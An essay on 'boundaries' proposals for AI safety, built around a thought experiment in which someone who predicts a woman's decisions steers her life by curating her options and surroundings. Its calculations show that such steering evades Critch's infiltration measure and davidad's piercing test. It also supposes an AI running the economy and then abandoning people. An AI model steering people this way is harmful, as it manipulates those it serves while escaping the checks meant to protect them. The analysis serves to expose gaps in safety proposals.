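# Controlling a person's surroundings without crossing their boundary

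## What a boundary protects and how surroundings shape choices

Some proposals for protecting people from much more capable minds start from a boundary, a layer between a person's inner states and the rest of the world that others may not cross without permission. The idea comes from political philosophy, and AI safety researchers have taken it up since 2022. A person's surroundings are everything outside the boundary that the person perceives, chooses among or feels the effects of. Whoever controls these surroundings can influence what the person does without crossing the boundary. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such influence wrongs anyone and what sort of rule could prevent it.

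Suppose Ruth moves to a new city at twenty-five. Someone who can predict her decisions very well controls most of what she encounters there, but nobody touches her, threatens her or tells her anything false. Street closures and bus timetables put her on a route to work that passes a particular evening college. Twenty employers would gladly hire her, but she receives letters from only three. The seating plan at a dinner puts her beside people she is bound to like. Her lease, pension and news subscription come with default settings, which she could change but mostly doesn't. At every step, Ruth thinks as she always has and does what seems best to her. Ten years later she runs a hospital department and has the friends, savings and opinions that the controller chose for her before she arrived. If she had been more cautious, or fonder of money, the controller would have changed the letters and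 the seating plan to produce the same result.

Steering a person means arranging their surroundings so that their own way of deciding leads to a result someone else has picked.

### The line around the person

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described a line that "circumscribes an area in moral space around an individual". In John Locke's view, a person's natural rights determine where the line is, while other theories use other considerations. Nozick also based the line on rights, which he understood as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (Fraser Institute, *Theory of Rights*, 2022). These constraints limit the means that others may use, however good their purpose. Nozick then asked whether others must stay out altogether or may cross the line if they pay enough compensation to leave the person no worse off than if they had not crossed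 it. He held that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings", so a surgeon who operates on a willing patient does not wrong them.

Nozick's line marks where a person's claims against other people begin. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wanted a boundary that an observer could find in the physical world. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and offers "membrane" as another name for it. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, network firewalls and national borders. A social norm, such as asking before you hug your boss, may protect such a layer but is distinct from it.

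Critch came to the idea through bargaining theory, which tries to predict or prescribe the deal two parties will reach. The standard solutions depend on a disagreement point, the outcome each party falls back on if the talks fail. That point stays fixed only if something shields it from the talks. For many people, a home that others leave alone provides this protection, since they can always leave the talks and go back to it. Critch also concluded that whether AI causes human extinction depends heavily on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind.

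*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of work on the idea, quotes Critch's aim of treating boundaries "as more fundamental than preferences". Preferences shift over time, and an AI system may cause some of those shifts. In Critch's view, a boundary has a relatively objective meaning that different observers can check, because its definition uses only causation and the flow of information. According to the same survey, the researcher known as davidad favours "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as a goal for powerful AI because it is far less ambitious than "human values". Two other writers point out in a summary of davidad's plan that such a goal would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which takes place inside the boundary.

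Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) sets out the structure by dividing the world into four parts:

- **Inner states**, which Critch calls the viscera: in Ruth's case her thoughts, memories and bodily condition.
- **Perceptions**, or the passive boundary: the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the letter as it meets Ruth's eye.
- **Actions**, or the active boundary: the features that the inner states mainly control, such as Ruth's signature on a contract.
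- **The environment**: everything else, including the employers, the streets and the person who drew up the seating plan.

The parts are defined by the direction of influence from one moment to the next, and need not occupy separate regions of space. The environment affects Ruth's inner states through her perceptions, and her inner states affect the environment through her actions. A decision rule describes what she will think and do next, given her present inner state, actions and perceptions. Real boundaries leak, so Critch adds a measure, infiltration, of outside influence that reaches inner states or actions without passing through perception, as a sedative in Ruth's coffee would.

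Critch illustrates a counterpart to consent with two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex proceeds in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. The test is whether the other party's own way of deciding kept working, as Ruth's did throughout.

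In the four-part division, the environment by definition mainly controls a person's perceptions. A creature whose perceptions did not respond to its environment could not find food, so a rule based on this division cannot forbid outside influence on perceptions as such. Critch does restrict that influence in one setting, when people are deciding whether to correct an AI system. In a passage the compilation quotes, Critch holds that the system must not be "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera (thoughts)" in a way that diminishes their autonomy to decide. But this restriction depends on "autonomy", a person's governing of their own life by their own reasoning and values, which the causal diagram does not define.

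### Choice architecture, nudges and defaults

Most of the vocabulary for what goes on outside the boundary comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Nudge* (2008), they invented a character called Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large city's schools. Carolyn discovers that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent by moving the dishes around, without changing the menu. She has to arrange the food somehow, and she could do it to make the pupils best off, to bring in the most profit, or at random. She can't simply defer to what the children would pick on their own, because what they pick depends on the arrangement.

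Carolyn is a choice architect, someone responsible for organising the context in which people decide. A doctor describing treatments and an official laying out a ballot paper are choice architects too. Thaler and Sunstein maintain that no design is neutral, and that most choice architects do not realise they are playing that role. The chooser may never notice the features involved. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) describe an environment full of features "noticed and unnoticed".

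A nudge is a restricted use of this power. It is any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", and the chooser must be able to avoid it easily and cheaply. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Critics object even to influence this mild. The restriction also matters here because nothing obliges Ruth's choice architect to observe it.

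The best-known kind of nudge is the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Thaler and Sunstein describe a dispute over an American education law that has schools give pupils' contact details to military recruiters but lets parents ask them not to. Some districts, including Fairport in New York State, withheld the details unless parents agreed to release them. The Defense and Education Departments insisted that the law required schools to release the details unless parents objected. Under either rule, parents could get the outcome they wanted by filling in a form, so the dispute was entirely about families who would not fill it in. Both sides evidently expected there to be many such families.

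Choice architects can sometimes avoid setting a default by requiring people to choose before they continue. Thaler and Sunstein think this suits simple yes-or-no questions better than complicated ones, where many people would rather have a sensible default. They also concede that architects do not always pick defaults for the chooser's benefit. Software often has default installation settings that help the user, but a default for marketing emails that serves the company.

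### Three levers outside the boundary

A choice architect who controls Ruth's surroundings can change which options she has, how they are presented, and what follows from choosing them. Nudges work almost entirely through presentation. *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) describes nudge policies as changing the way options are presented, "rather than changing the options themselves or incentivizing or coercing people". Ruth's choice architect never coerces her, but is free to change the options and incentives as well as the presentation.

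Control over **which options exist** is the strongest of these powers when the architect can predict the chooser. Suppose Ruth would rank four jobs, from most to least liked, as teaching, hospital, law and brewing, and the architect wants her in the hospital. The architect only has to keep teaching posts from coming to her notice. She then compares three real offers and takes the hospital job because she likes it best of the three. To get her into law, the architect would remove both teaching and the hospital. If a menu needs only two entries to count as a choice, an architect who knows Ruth's ranking can get her to choose any option except the one she likes least. A menu selected this way from a larger set is a curated menu, and it looks like any other menu to the chooser.

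**How options appear** covers order, wording, prominence and defaults. These affect choices most when people are nearly indifferent or not paying attention, which is true of a large share of everyday decisions.

**The consequences of a choice** include pay, prices, delays, other people's approval and the effort of changing one's mind later. A salary supplement could make the hospital Ruth's favourite even with the teaching post still available. Friction makes an option less attractive. Thaler and Sunstein call obstructive friction "sludge", and UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that takes subscriptions with one click but accepts cancellations only by telephone during limited hours.

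These levers overlap a little. Thaler and Sunstein admit in a footnote that putting sweets somewhere obscure increases the mental effort of choosing them, so changing the presentation also slightly changes the incentives. They count such a measure as a nudge only if the added effort stays small.

Nozick recognized that other people determine which options a person has. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how to rank the members of the opposite sex. The top pair marry, which removes everyone else's first choice, and the pairing continues down the ranking until the last two, Z and Z′, can marry only each other or nobody. The others have shaped "the external environment of options" in which these two decide. Nozick argues that Z and Z′ still marry voluntarily because everyone above them acted within their rights.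 In his view, limits on a person's alternatives make an action non-voluntary only if other people imposed those limits without having the right to.

Other people's decisions have similarly narrowed Ruth's options. But none of the fifty people above Z and Z′ married in order to bring about that last wedding, whereas a single party chose each of Ruth's limits because of where it would lead her. Schmidt and Engelen accept that deliberate choice architecture raises worries about manipulation and abuse of power that accidental influences do not. They add that the realistic alternative to a government's deliberate design is often a company's.

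### Force, lies and deprivation

Steering is easy to run together with wrongs that boundary rules already handle, or that need rules of their own.

Force is the clearest of these. Locking Ruth in the hospital crosses her boundary in both Nozick's sense and Critch's. Threats are harder to classify because a threat, like a salary supplement, attaches a consequence to a choice. But with "Take the hospital job or I will break your arm", the consequence would itself violate a boundary. The architect in Ruth's case uses only consequences that would each be permissible on their own.

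No one lies to her either. All three letters and every form she signs are honest. But she doesn't know about the seventeen other employers or who decided that she would hear from three. Philosophers have had trouble classifying this sort of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, then raises the question of whether everything that is neither must be manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter, also considers deception and finds that no good theory explains manipulation in terms of any one of the three or a combination of them. The word "steering" avoids that dispute because it describes what the architect does and leaves open whether it is manipulative.

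Deprivation is the hardest to separate, because it too happens outside the boundary. Nozick saw that a malicious neighbour could trap a man without touching him by buying all the land around him. A reader's comment under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes a larger-scale version, in which an AI system runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, then stops maintaining it and lets them die, all without crossing any boundary. The compilation's author replied that if the system had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be theft, but this does not cover a system that made no such agreement.

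Nozick's own remedy was a proviso, adapted from Locke, that nobody may acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if they were still free to use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore cannot charge what he likes, and the owner of the only island in reach cannot order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. The proviso does little for Ruth, who has water, wages and a pension, because Nozick set the baseline so low that only something like a catastrophe would breach it. She may well be richer than she would have been if left to chance. Nozick also allowed that a researcher who invents a drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, since refusing deprives nobody of anything they would otherwise have had. Much of what Ruth's choice architect does likewise consists of offers made to her or withheld by people who are free to do either.

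These exclusions leave a person with an intact boundary, true beliefs and enough to live on, whose life has followed a course someone else chose. Does this steering violate her boundary, on some better understanding of what a boundary is? If not, what other protection could stop it?

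## How control of surroundings can leave the boundary uncrossed

Critch's definition of a boundary is precise enough to calculate whether the choice architect ever crosses Ruth's. By that definition, the architect never does, however skillfully they design the streets, letters and seating plans.

### Infiltration, in bits

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* treats the world as a chain of states, one for each time step, in which the past affects the future only through the present. In Critch's notation, the four parts of each state are V (viscera, or inner state), A (actions), P (perceptions) and E (environment). The subscript t marks the present step and t+1 the next. Infiltration is

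Infil = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

where I stands for mutual information, the vertical bar means "given", and Agg combines the values for all the time steps into one number, for instance their average or their maximum.

Mutual information comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, as Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues explain in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014). If it rains on half of all days and Ruth carries an umbrella on exactly those days, the rain and the umbrella share one bit, but if she carries it every day, they share none.

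Suppose an observer knows everything about Ruth's inner state, actions and perceptions, and tries to predict what she will think and do next. The infiltration at that step is how much the prediction improves, in bits, when the observer also learns the state of the environment. If her coffee contains a sedative, the improvement is large, because the observer can then predict that she will fall asleep, which nothing in her thoughts or the taste of the coffee indicated.

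Suppose nobody drugs Ruth and her decision rule runs undisturbed. The rule depends only on V, A and P, so an observer who knows those gains nothing from learning E. The mutual information is therefore zero at every step, and infiltration is zero whether it is the average or the maximum over steps. Critch likewise states that a decision rule can describe a person perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

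This argument doesn't depend on how the environment changes. Critch calls the law governing those changes the situation rule, and it gives the next perceptions and environment from the present A, P and E. All of the architect's work goes into this rule. Infiltration is zero whether the rule is as simple as the weather or the product of enormous computing power aimed at Ruth alone, because whatever the architect does reaches her through her perceptions, which the formula takes as given.

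Changes to Ruth's tastes can also leave her boundary uncrossed. Her tastes are part of V, and her decision rule covers how V changes in response to what she perceives. Ten years of dinners next to hospital managers may lead her to admire them, and the crossing would still measure zero bits. Some economists separate influence on tastes from influence on information. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026), for example, models someone who controls what another person learns and can also pay to shift that person's taste. Critch's measure treats both alike as long as the shift in taste comes through the senses.

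Foresight doesn't show that the architect has crossed Ruth's boundary either. V is her complete inner state, so an architect who could predict her every whim from the condition of her brain would know nothing that V doesn't already contain. Critch also requires that a person's choices and the environment leave the person's decision rule able to keep working, and nothing the architect does stops Ruth's from working.

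### Two paths to work

Ruth can walk to work through the park or along the canal. If yesterday's walk went well, she takes the same path again with probability 0.9. If it went badly, she switches with probability 0.9. In neutral surroundings, where chance alone makes half of her walks on either path go well, she takes each path half the time.

The architect tosses a coin to pick a target path, and the coin selects the canal. From then on the canal walk always goes well, with dry paving and a friendly face at the lock, and the park walk always goes badly and leaves Ruth muddy. Each day, she repeats the previous day's walk with probability 0.9 if it went well and switches paths with probability 0.9 if it went badly. So from the second day on, she takes the canal path with probability 0.9, whatever she did the day before.

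How much control is this? Before the coin lands, Ruth's path on any later day is a fifty-fifty matter, which is one bit of uncertainty. For someone who knows the target, the odds are 90 to 10, and the uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The target and each day's choice therefore share about 0.53 bits. Infiltration, meanwhile, is 0 bits. An observer who knows which path Ruth took yesterday and how the walk went can already predict today's path with 90 percent confidence, and learning the target does not improve the prediction at all. (To fit Critch's timing, split each day into two steps, so that the outcome of a walk reaches P before she chooses again.)

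The example needs the coin toss because mutual information measures how far two things vary together. An architect who always preferred the canal would share no bits with Ruth's choices, even though she would walk there just as often. Infiltration has the same weakness. If every possible history under consideration has the same sedative in every cup of coffee, the sedative adds nothing to the measured infiltration, because there is no history without it for comparison.

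The same amount of control can occur with or without infiltration, as a small change to the story shows. Each day, the architect tosses a new coin to pick tomorrow's path. If the coin picks the path Ruth took today, the architect makes today's walk go well, and otherwise makes it go badly. Ruth then follows the coin 90 percent of the time, which gives 0.53 bits of control and 0 bits of infiltration. A second architect leaves the walks to chance and gives Ruth a drug that makes her follow the coin 90 percent of the time regardless of how yesterday's walk went. Control is again 0.53 bits, but infiltration is now also 0.53 bits, so a limit on infiltration stops only the second architect.

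The architect can steer Ruth to the extent that she learns from experience. If she followed her experience with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the architect's share would drop to about 0.12 bits, and at 0.99 it would rise to about 0.92. She could escape this influence entirely by tossing her own coin each morning, but she would then walk through the mud half of the time. The coin toss is an example of the "evasive maneuvers" that *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, supposes people would take if they feared being predicted.

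### Measures that do pick up the architect

Other researchers have proposed measures of outside influence that make no allowance for perception. Krakauer and colleagues wanted to find where a biological individual ends and its surroundings begin, without assuming that individuals are cells, bodies or colonies. They divide the world into only a system S and an environment E, and calculate I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), the new information that flows into the system at each step. If Ruth's experience of the walk counts as part of the environment, the architect with the daily coin scores 0.53 bits on this measure.

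Unfortunately, neutral surroundings also produce a high score. Ruth's next choice depends on whether a walk was pleasant just as strongly when chance decides the outcome as when an architect does. The measure is a good guide to how much the outside world affects her, so anyone who pays attention to the outside world will score high.

A second candidate is non-heteronomy, a measure from Bertschinger's work with other colleagues that *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes. It is the uncertainty that remains about an agent's next state once the environment's state is known. The less uncertainty remains, the more the environment settles what the agent does. Knowing the architect's target reduces the uncertainty about Ruth's path from one bit to 0.47, so this measure also detects the steering. But suppose there is no architect, and a neighbour keeps a diary of Ruth's walks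 and how they went. The diary is part of the environment, and anyone who reads it can predict her next path with 90 percent confidence. Non-heteronomy falls to the same 0.47 bits, although the neighbour has never influenced her.

Ruth's case looked like steering because the architect would have arranged her surroundings differently to get the same result if she had been a different person. Neither calculation includes this, because each counts only the bits in what actually passes between Ruth and the world.

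### A menu of five

The architect of the two paths got a 90 percent success rate. With control over which options exist, the rate can be 100 percent.

Suppose Ruth wants to take one evening course and ranks the five available, from best to worst, as pottery, Spanish, chess, bookkeeping and welding. She always picks the best course on the list in front of her. If the architect wants her to take bookkeeping, the college brochure can offer only bookkeeping and welding. An architect who picks a target at random from the first four courses, then prints a brochure offering it with a worse one, gets the target every time. The target and Ruth's choice share two bits of information, the maximum for four equally likely targets. Infiltration is still zero, because Ruth's response to a given brochure does not depend on why it contains those courses.

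The less Ruth likes a course, the fewer brochures will lead her to choose it. Of the 26 possible brochures with at least two courses, she would freely choose pottery from fifteen, Spanish from seven, chess from three, bookkeeping from one and welding from none. Longer menus restrict the architect more. If there are n options and the menu must list m of them, the architect can make any of the person's top n − m + 1 options the favourite on the menu. In Ruth's job search, with twenty employers and three letters, any of her first eighteen choices could have become the job she freely preferred. If a rule had required the architect to send ten letters, any of her first eleven still could have.

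The architect does not need to know much about Ruth, either. To design a brochure with two courses, the architect only needs to know that she prefers the target to one other course.

She might wonder why there is no pottery and go looking for it. But searching is an action, and what she finds reaches her as a perception. An architect with enough control can arrange for the pottery class to be full. This takes more arranging but doesn't change the infiltration.

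Researchers have long studied steering by taking options away. In the classic economic models of delegation, which go back to Bengt Holmström's work in 1977, one party restricts the actions open to another and expects the other to choose among them for private reasons. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* describes this as a trade-off between discretion and control, since the person choosing often knows things that the person restricting the options does not. In environment design, a field of computer science, an interested party tries to affect an agent's decisions with as few changes to its surroundings as possible. According to *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), earlier work searched for actions to remove, usually so that an observer could recognise the agent's goal sooner. The paper proposes letting the interested party pursue other aims as well, including constraining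 which plans the agent follows.

### Learning the rule from outside

Both architects need some knowledge of how Ruth decides, so a ban on extracting it might seem to be a way to stop them. Critch's formalism has a second measure that looks suited to the job. Exfiltration is the leakage of inner information into the outside world other than through actions:

Exfil = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

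Exfiltration is the reverse of infiltration. An observer who knows Ruth's actions, her perceptions and the whole environment tries to predict the next state of the outside world, and exfiltration is how much the prediction improves when the observer also learns her thoughts. If a hidden scanner records her brain activity, her thoughts affect the contents of a hard disk without her doing anything, so exfiltration is positive. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* contrasts this mind-reading with the ordinary case, where people express themselves and others interpret their words and actions. Boundary researchers have given exfiltration less attention than infiltration. In *Agent membranes and causal distance*, Lakin (2024) treats low infiltration as the sign of an unpierced membrane and only wonders whether exfiltration is worth tracking too.

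A ban on exfiltration would outlaw the scanner, but the architect doesn't need one. The formula takes Ruth's actions as given, just as the other formula takes her perceptions as given, so the ban doesn't cover what she reveals by acting. The architect can use a record of her actions and what she perceived before them to work out her decision rule, as far as it shows in her behaviour.

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), a designer rearranges an artificial agent's surroundings so that its work does less incidental damage. The designer can't see the agent's internal model, and instead records which action the agent takes in each state during a finite number of demonstrations. If the demonstrations cover every state the agent can reach, the designer recovers its complete policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic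 Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of boundaries. Given the joint statistics of what an agent observes and what it does, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action after any sequence of observations. Two agents with different insides but the same statistics at the boundary will therefore affect their surroundings in the same way.

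For Ruth's walks, the architect has to estimate only how often she repeats a good walk and how often she abandons a bad one. A hundred observations of each would typically put both estimates within about three percentage points of the truth. Experimenters have also learned human volunteers' decision rules from their recorded choices. Ruth's whole life is a much harder case, because her inner state changes and a record covers only the situations she has met. But an architect who controls her surroundings can create a missing situation and see what she does.

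People give some things away unintentionally. *Respect for Boundaries as Non-Arbitrary Coordination Norms* retells, in Critch's terms, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a person selling a used computer. The seller hopes for 500 to 800 dollars, the buyer would pay 400 to 600, and they would normally settle at around 550. A buyer who is good at reading people notices that the seller looks pleased and pushes the price down. The article describes the seller's boundary as keeping private thoughts from the buyer. On Critch's formula, however, the buyer's discovery involves no exfiltration if a pleased expression counts as an action.

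Ruth could in principle study the architect in return. Beck and Ramstead point out that their mathematics is symmetric, so the same record also contains the environment's "policy", or how the surroundings respond to what the agent does. If Ruth kept a diary, she would soon find that the canal is always pleasant and the park always unpleasant. But she could not tell from the diary whether somebody arranged this or the park just drains badly.

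A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* made a similar complaint in security terms. Knowing that an attacker can reach you only through your senses, not by a side channel, "doesn't help very much" if that attack works. The reader suggested that a mind facing a superintelligent environment might have to live without any outside input, possibly until it could handle some. The article's author agreed with the complaint and hoped that a later proposal would answer it. Under davidad's alternative definition, an influence pierces a boundary when it makes a normally accurate model of the person fail. That definition does not catch this kind of steering either.

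### Whether such a boundary can be drawn around a moving person

All of this assumes that someone can say which parts of the world are Ruth. Critch briefly describes a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside, so anyone who knows their values learns nothing more about one side from the other. "Directed" refers to the separate channels for perception and action.

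Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presented an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no Markov blanket fits a living agent. The argument models the physical world as a network of variables, each belonging to a particular place and time. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables. A rock that stays put is easy to enclose, but Ruth may turn left or right depending on what she sees, so no fixed set of places and times contains all of her and nothing else. The model could instead include a variable labelled "Ruth" that follows her wherever she goes, but whoever builds it would already have to know what Ruth is, and so wouldn't need the blanket to find her.

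John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that this argument rules out only blankets made of fixed pieces of the network. A blanket can consist of any quantities that do the screening, such as the temperature of Ruth's skin and the light falling on it, wherever her skin is. Demski accepted that the argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption and marked the post as no longer endorsed. But Critch needs a boundary with an input side and an output side, and quantities chosen only for their statistics may not have a causal direction.

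That worry affects the calculations above, because infiltration has no meaning until someone has separated perceptions from actions. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, commenting on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, doubted that every feature of a boundary can be classed as only one or the other. For example, when Ruth rides a bus to work, the bus infiltrates her throughout the ride if her position counts as one of her actions, but not at all if it counts as a perception. Critch suggested classifying each feature by how much control the person and the environment each have over it, using a formula from game theory for dividing credit. However her position on the bus is classified, the letters, brochures and muddy paths still reach Ruth through her eyes and feet. If the critics are right, a rule against infiltration may be impossible to state precisely, but if Critch and Wentworth are right, it can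 be stated, and an architect can comply with it while steering her.

More recently, researchers have worked on finding moving boundaries in data. Beck and Ramstead let the labels "inside", "boundary" and "environment" pass from one piece of matter to another over time, and their algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a simulated cell. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, proposes defining boundaries by properties that stay constant as an agent moves, and allows a small amount of leakage because every real boundary leaks. His program groups variables that share information and tests whether each group has a blanket. It worked on simple simulated agents, but when agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, it quickly merged them into one. Ruth and her architect interact every day, so a detector with that flaw might put them both inside a single boundary,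 and then even a sedative in her coffee would not count as crossing it.

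## The view that outside steering is not a boundary violation

Some boundary researchers think the architect's score of zero bits is the right result. They want a boundary that protects Ruth's body and mind and leaves the rest of her life to other rules. The most detailed defence comes from davidad (David Dalrymple), who made boundaries part of a plan for safe AI that the British government's research agency ARIA later funded.

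### The case for a narrow boundary

Following a rule based on what people want requires finding out what they want, and their preferences show only indirectly, in their behaviour. Ruth might have chosen teaching at twenty-five, but at thirty-five she wouldn't leave the hospital, so an AI system told to satisfy her preferences has to decide which of them to satisfy. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) illustrates the alternative with a bacterium, whose membrane you can leave intact without finding out what it wants. Critch also puts boundaries before preferences.

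Rival powers may also find it easier to agree on a narrow rule and check that an AI system follows it. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines the United States and China building a superintelligent AI together to keep the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, popularised by Nozick, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The governments would first agree on a written list of the system's duties, then get enough access to its training to confirm that it had no others. The list could include stopping invasions and engineered plagues, but a duty to stop anyone from arranging anyone else's choices would be much harder to agree on and check.

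*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) makes a similar case for regulation. A household robot's goal might be to keep the house clean, under the constraints that it must not harm visitors or damage their property. All AI systems could share constraints like these, whatever their goals. Regulators could then write one technical standard, which engineers could test more thoroughly than separate rules for each machine.

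A narrow boundary also has a modest purpose, since it is meant to help humans survive and doesn't have to make anyone's life go well. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), which davidad endorsed, collects his statements on the subject. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of something that is good enough to use. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" holds that people can write down a set of features of the future that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and that doing so would make human survival very likely. He hoped that boundary violations would supply those features.

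In 2022, davidad sketched a goal for his own version of a night watchman. The system's score would be the score of its worst-off citizen, based on how badly others had violated that citizen's boundary and how far the citizen fell short of a basic share of natural resources. The best possible score is zero, so once everyone reaches it, the system gains nothing by doing more. It can also never make up for violating one person's boundary by making other people happier. Ruth, unharmed and well paid, would score zero for all ten years.

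However, this goal gives a powerful system a reason to steer people. If a violent man is likely to attack his former wife, the system could prevent the attack by arranging a job offer for him in another city, and the steering wouldn't lower its score. Many people would welcome this as gentler than arrest, but the score doesn't limit how much the system may steer people. Nozick's side constraints avoid this problem because they restrict each party's own conduct and don't require anyone to minimise violations overall. Lakin also disagreed with giving an AI system the task of minimising violations.

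A rule that covered all of Ruth's surroundings would also make ordinary life impossible. Every employer who writes to her changes her options, and so does every employer who hires someone else. A friend who knows she is shy and seats her next to someone kind has predicted her behaviour and arranged her surroundings to get a result he picked. Most parents and teachers do the same.

### Piercing as a failure of prediction

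A reader of Lakin's post asked what it means to "pierce" a membrane and listed seven test cases. In reply, davidad gave a definition that compares two models of the same person.

The first, the boundary model, is Critch's simplified picture, in which perception and action are the only links between Ruth's mind and the outside world. The second model divides the world into the same parts but allows any causal link between them, including a direct one from the environment to her thoughts. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the boundary model's predictions worse, relative to the second model's, than they would have been without the action.

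In the sedative example, Ruth drinks her coffee at ten, and the boundary model gives her a 99 percent chance of being awake at eleven. The freer model can include a link from the drug to her brain, so it gives a 98 percent chance that she will be asleep. She falls asleep. The boundary model's error is about 6.6 bits of surprise, and the freer model's is about 0.03. Without the drug, they would have done equally well, so whoever drugged the coffee pierced her boundary. When Ruth reads three letters and takes the hospital job, both models include the letters and predict her choice equally well, so the letters didn't pierce her boundary. Ordinary unpredictability doesn't count as piercing either, because if she tosses a coin to choose her path, neither model can predict her choice better than the other.

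This measure resembles Critch's infiltration but differs in two ways. It compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so it can detect a sedative that is in every cup, which infiltration misses. It also relies on a model of people in typical conditions. An influence can therefore pierce the boundary by pushing someone outside those conditions, even if it arrives through the senses.

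These were davidad's verdicts on the test cases:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Other goals have to secure food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not a counterfactual impact |
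| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone free food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | The person has the usual control over whether to accept |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an ad they just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits tendencies that are not corrupted |
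| Showing someone the ad as well | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad's effect is typical of human interaction |

The bad trade is the closest to Ruth's case. Someone predicts what a person will do and makes an offer that takes advantage of the prediction. Davidad does not consider it a violation to exploit tendencies that are "not counterfactually corrupted", where "corrupted" presumably means altered by an earlier piercing. This view permits more than Ruth's architect needs, because the trade is bad for the person who accepts it. Under this view, an architect could use Ruth's habits to make her poor, as well as rich, without violating her boundary.

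The verdict on food shows why davidad never proposed to rely on boundaries alone. He thought an AI system would also need "a handful of constructive goals", such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, he agreed that protecting boundaries would achieve much of what "safety" should mean in AI safety, but not all of it. He also said he wanted boundaries to help formalise rules against harming people and disrespecting their autonomy. But none of the constructive goals he gave as examples concerns who arranges a person's choices, so if steering does disrespect autonomy, his proposal leaves it out.

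Another reader asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary when the cell lets it in, as cells often do, and if so, how this differs from taking in nutrients, given that the theory may not refer to preferences. The definition suggests that the difference is in how the cell behaves afterward. An infected cell stops behaving as a model of a healthy cell predicts, while a fed cell carries on as before. By this standard, Ruth is like the fed cell, because she still behaves exactly as a good model of her predicts.

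### Advertising and superpersuasion

davidad was least certain about the ad. He thought it doesn't pierce the boundary if its effect on how people decide is typical of human interaction, but that an unprecedented "superstimulus", something far more compelling than people normally encounter, would. He added that existing advertising is "already pretty bad" and called this "a weak point of the «boundaries» concept". He wanted additional criteria to prevent psychological harm, including from superpersuasion, the ability to persuade people far more effectively than any human can.

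Davidad suggested two approaches. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Human-level AI systems, running in isolation, would review each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The other is to adopt the writer Mariven's test for deception. That test requires modeling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad considered not entirely accurate scientifically.

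Neither would help Ruth much. Nobody deceives her. The letters are messages, but the employers wrote them, and street closures and seating plans aren't messages. A ban on messages might even make this kind of steering more common, because changing someone's surroundings would be the main way left to influence them.

### Ordinary surroundings, designed for one person

The architect's steering might still count as a violation under one part of davidad's definition. An input pierces the boundary if it exceeds the boundary's "operating conditions", the range of states in which the model is meant to work. Ten years of surroundings designed around one person might fall outside that range, even though everything in them is ordinary.

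Taken one at a time, the inputs clearly don't cross the person's boundary. A muddy path, a letter from a hospital and an amusing dinner companion are all within the normal range.

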